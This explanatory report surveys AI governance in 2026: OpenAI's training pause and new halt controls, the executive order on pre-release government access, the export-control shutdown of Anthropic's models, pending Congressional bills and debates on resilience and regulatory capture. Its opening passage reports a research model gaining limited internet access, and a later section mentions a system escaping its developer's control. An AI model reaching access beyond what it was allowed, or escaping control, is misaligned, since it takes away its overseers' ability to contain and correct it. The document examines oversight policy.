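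OpenAI supplied a better example of adaptation. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes what it changed. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a model is safe. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

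These rules are specific and were written within weeks of a failure. But OpenAI decides whether it has followed them, and an internal rule depends on employees who are willing to object. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the company fired three employees in October, one of whom said the reason was "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI".

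State law has made some of these promises firmer. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can still revise their frameworks, but they have to publish the changes and explain why they made them.

### A voluntary framework and a compulsory shutdown

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models.

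Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considered this the basic structure of a workable system, but objected that companies could ignore it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worried more about the executive's wide discretion, since the order sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relied on existing budgets. For example, the Treasury was to lead a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but had not specifically requested money for it in the next year's budget.

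On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic then shut off both models for every customer, probably because it could not quickly check users' nationality.

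The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on July 1, under what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls "a fragile truce". The government also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

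CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer found that the results had little influence. No law required anyone to consider CAISI's findings, and the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the administration still had not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

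The order was a lawful change of policy, and the use of export controls was an adaptation, since officials applied an old power to a new danger. It gave the government a way to stop a dangerous model, which it had lacked in practice. The secrecy is a serious weakness because outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying the rules consistently or whether the rules have changed. It isn't decay, though, because there was no earlier public framework to lose.

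### Three bills in December

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee in the House of Representatives, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of the year's main proposals was the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by developer size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

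After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the proposals became tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Any would need President Trump's signature, and none had become law by early December.

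The White House's new AI task force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If they comply, it may be partly because they remember what happened in June.

### What could survive a change of government

The unpublished framework is the easiest to undo. A new president could abandon it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order, and the public might not know what had been dropped. Decisions under export controls are almost as easy to reverse, although the law behind them would remain.

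Neither the British institute nor CAISI has a law of its own, but both have survived a change of governing party. The British institute has also survived a further change of prime minister, and Burnham publicly credited Sunak with founding it. CAISI survived with much less influence. The difference seems to be that successive British governments wanted the institute, so over a few years political support may matter more than legal form.

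A law that sets up an institution doesn't guarantee its funding either. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent technical advice, and stopped funding it in 1995 without repealing the law that established it. A bill now before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make CAISI harder to abolish quietly, but a hostile administration could still appoint a weak director and ignore CAISI's findings.

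The EU AI Act is probably the most durable arrangement, because changing it takes agreement between the Parliament and most member states. State laws such as California's don't depend on who is president, unless the federal government overrides them. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI.

Skilled people and their methods can also outlast a government, whatever the law says. A test of an AI model's hacking ability works just as well after a change of minister. But the people who know how to run it can usually earn far more at an AI company.

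### How much three years can show

All six arrangements in the table still existed in December 2026, but we can infer very little from this about how durable they are. If each had a 5 percent chance of ending every year, independently of the others, the chance that all six would last three years, which is longer than the UN panel has existed, would be about 40 percent (0.95^18). If the yearly risk were 1 percent, it would be about 83 percent. Their survival so far is therefore quite likely whether such bodies typically last for twenty years or for a hundred.

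The record is better evidence of how fast governments and companies change these arrangements. Governments renamed both institutes within two years, and the leading companies weakened their promises within two years of the Seoul summit. An institute's name is also a poor guide to its work, since the British institute dropped the word "safety" from its name and continued its safety work.

It is much harder to say whether any of this has made AI safer. The British institute helped by finding vulnerabilities that developers could then fix, but nobody knows what would have happened without its work. These bodies have neither failed to prevent a catastrophe nor clearly averted one. Meanwhile, AI advanced so quickly that an institution could improve every year and still fall behind. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*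 (2026), the British institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

### Strengthening the institutions that already exist

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI models need special controls. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI's effects will spread over decades, as electricity's did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also deny that safety is a property of a model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so email filters and bank security are the better defence.

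They therefore recommend resilience, which means strengthening many separate defences so that no single failure is disastrous. They support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research on risks. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, because this concentrates power and creates a single point of failure.

This is still a case for maintaining institutions, mostly hospitals, banks, courts and security agencies. These already have budgets and legal powers, which is a considerable advantage over starting from nothing. The vulnerability clearinghouse in Trump's order fits this approach well, but its lack of dedicated money shows that even a popular defensive measure can go unfunded.

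The main question is whether society can recover from the worst failures in time. Burnham told the committee that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Resilience is necessary against such attacks and may be enough if each one does limited damage. It offers much less protection against a system that escapes its developer's control, and very little if AI progress leaves older institutions no time to adjust.

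### Policy that works when parts of government fail

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws should keep working when an important part of government is incompetent or hostile, just as an airliner can land after losing an engine. Its main criticism is that American AI policy under both parties has relied on the executive branch.

One of the essay's examples is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. Suppose an engineer warns that a model helped testers design a weapon, and the company fires her. She may have no protection now, because most existing laws cover reports of illegal conduct and the company may have broken no law. The bill would protect a reasonable report of a substantial danger to public safety. She would first complain to the Labor Department. If it made no final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court, so officials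 could not block her by doing nothing. According to the essay, however, a hostile department could issue a hasty ruling before the deadline.

Its other proposal is to give technical experts to Congress, by reviving something like the Office of Technology Assessment, and to state attorneys general, who enforce many of the laws that apply to AI. Then no single office could leave everyone else uninformed by silencing its own experts, as the White House partly did with CAISI.

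Backups are a sound idea, but they have to be able to fail independently of one another. The whistleblower bill relies on federal courts, and the history of the Voting Rights Act shows that courts can also weaken a protection. The essay acknowledges that spreading authority among many bodies slows a good administration as well as a bad one, and that some states will write poor rules.

### Preparing for a crisis

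Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules are nearly impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspectors who want access to confidential model weights. An earlier essay in Just Security argued more generally that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

A crisis might change this, as the financial crash of 2008 led to stricter international rules for banks. But Wilkinson and colleagues found that responses to a crisis work best when the institutions, experts and monitoring equipment already exist. Governments should therefore draft treaties in advance, give safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and agree on how to shut down a dangerous model. Some preparations don't need a new agreement between states. Chatham House suggests, for instance, that the Financial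 Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

The events of June 2026 support this advice on a small scale. When American officials became alarmed about a model, they used export controls because that power was already available, even though it was poorly suited to a product with customers worldwide. An institute with a legal emergency role might have responded more narrowly.

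Still, crises are an unreliable way to get governments to act. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Their approach also assumes that the first serious AI crisis will be bad enough to persuade governments but mild enough to leave them able to act.

### New regulators, and who benefits from them

In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the Senate for government-set standards and mandatory audits. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). The record of the White House and Seoul promises supports this argument.

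The choice of department to house the regulator would matter because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with blocking a profitable model. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, State or War instead. The old arms control agency was independent of the State Department for a similar reason.

Some critics fear that a new regulator would mostly help the companies it regulates. Just Security's essay suggests that large firms call for regulation partly because they hope it will raise their competitors' costs, as drug-safety rules do for small innovators. The FRONTIER Act puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers to avoid this. That seems a good answer to the cost problem, but it leaves those companies with the strongest reason to influence the rules.

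AI companies are already trying to shape the laws that govern them. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have prevented stronger regulation later. Anthropic said that it would rewrite a disputed section on state laws. Governments can also come to depend on AI companies without any lobbying. Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory is to receive up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products the AI Security Institute tests.

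Regulation can slow useful work too. For almost three weeks in June, no customer anywhere could use Fable 5, including people with no connection to any security risk. But that delay came from an improvised use of power rather than from a regulator with published rules. A letter that takes a product away the same day gives a company no chance to plan, as it could for a 30-day review it knew about in advance. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation.
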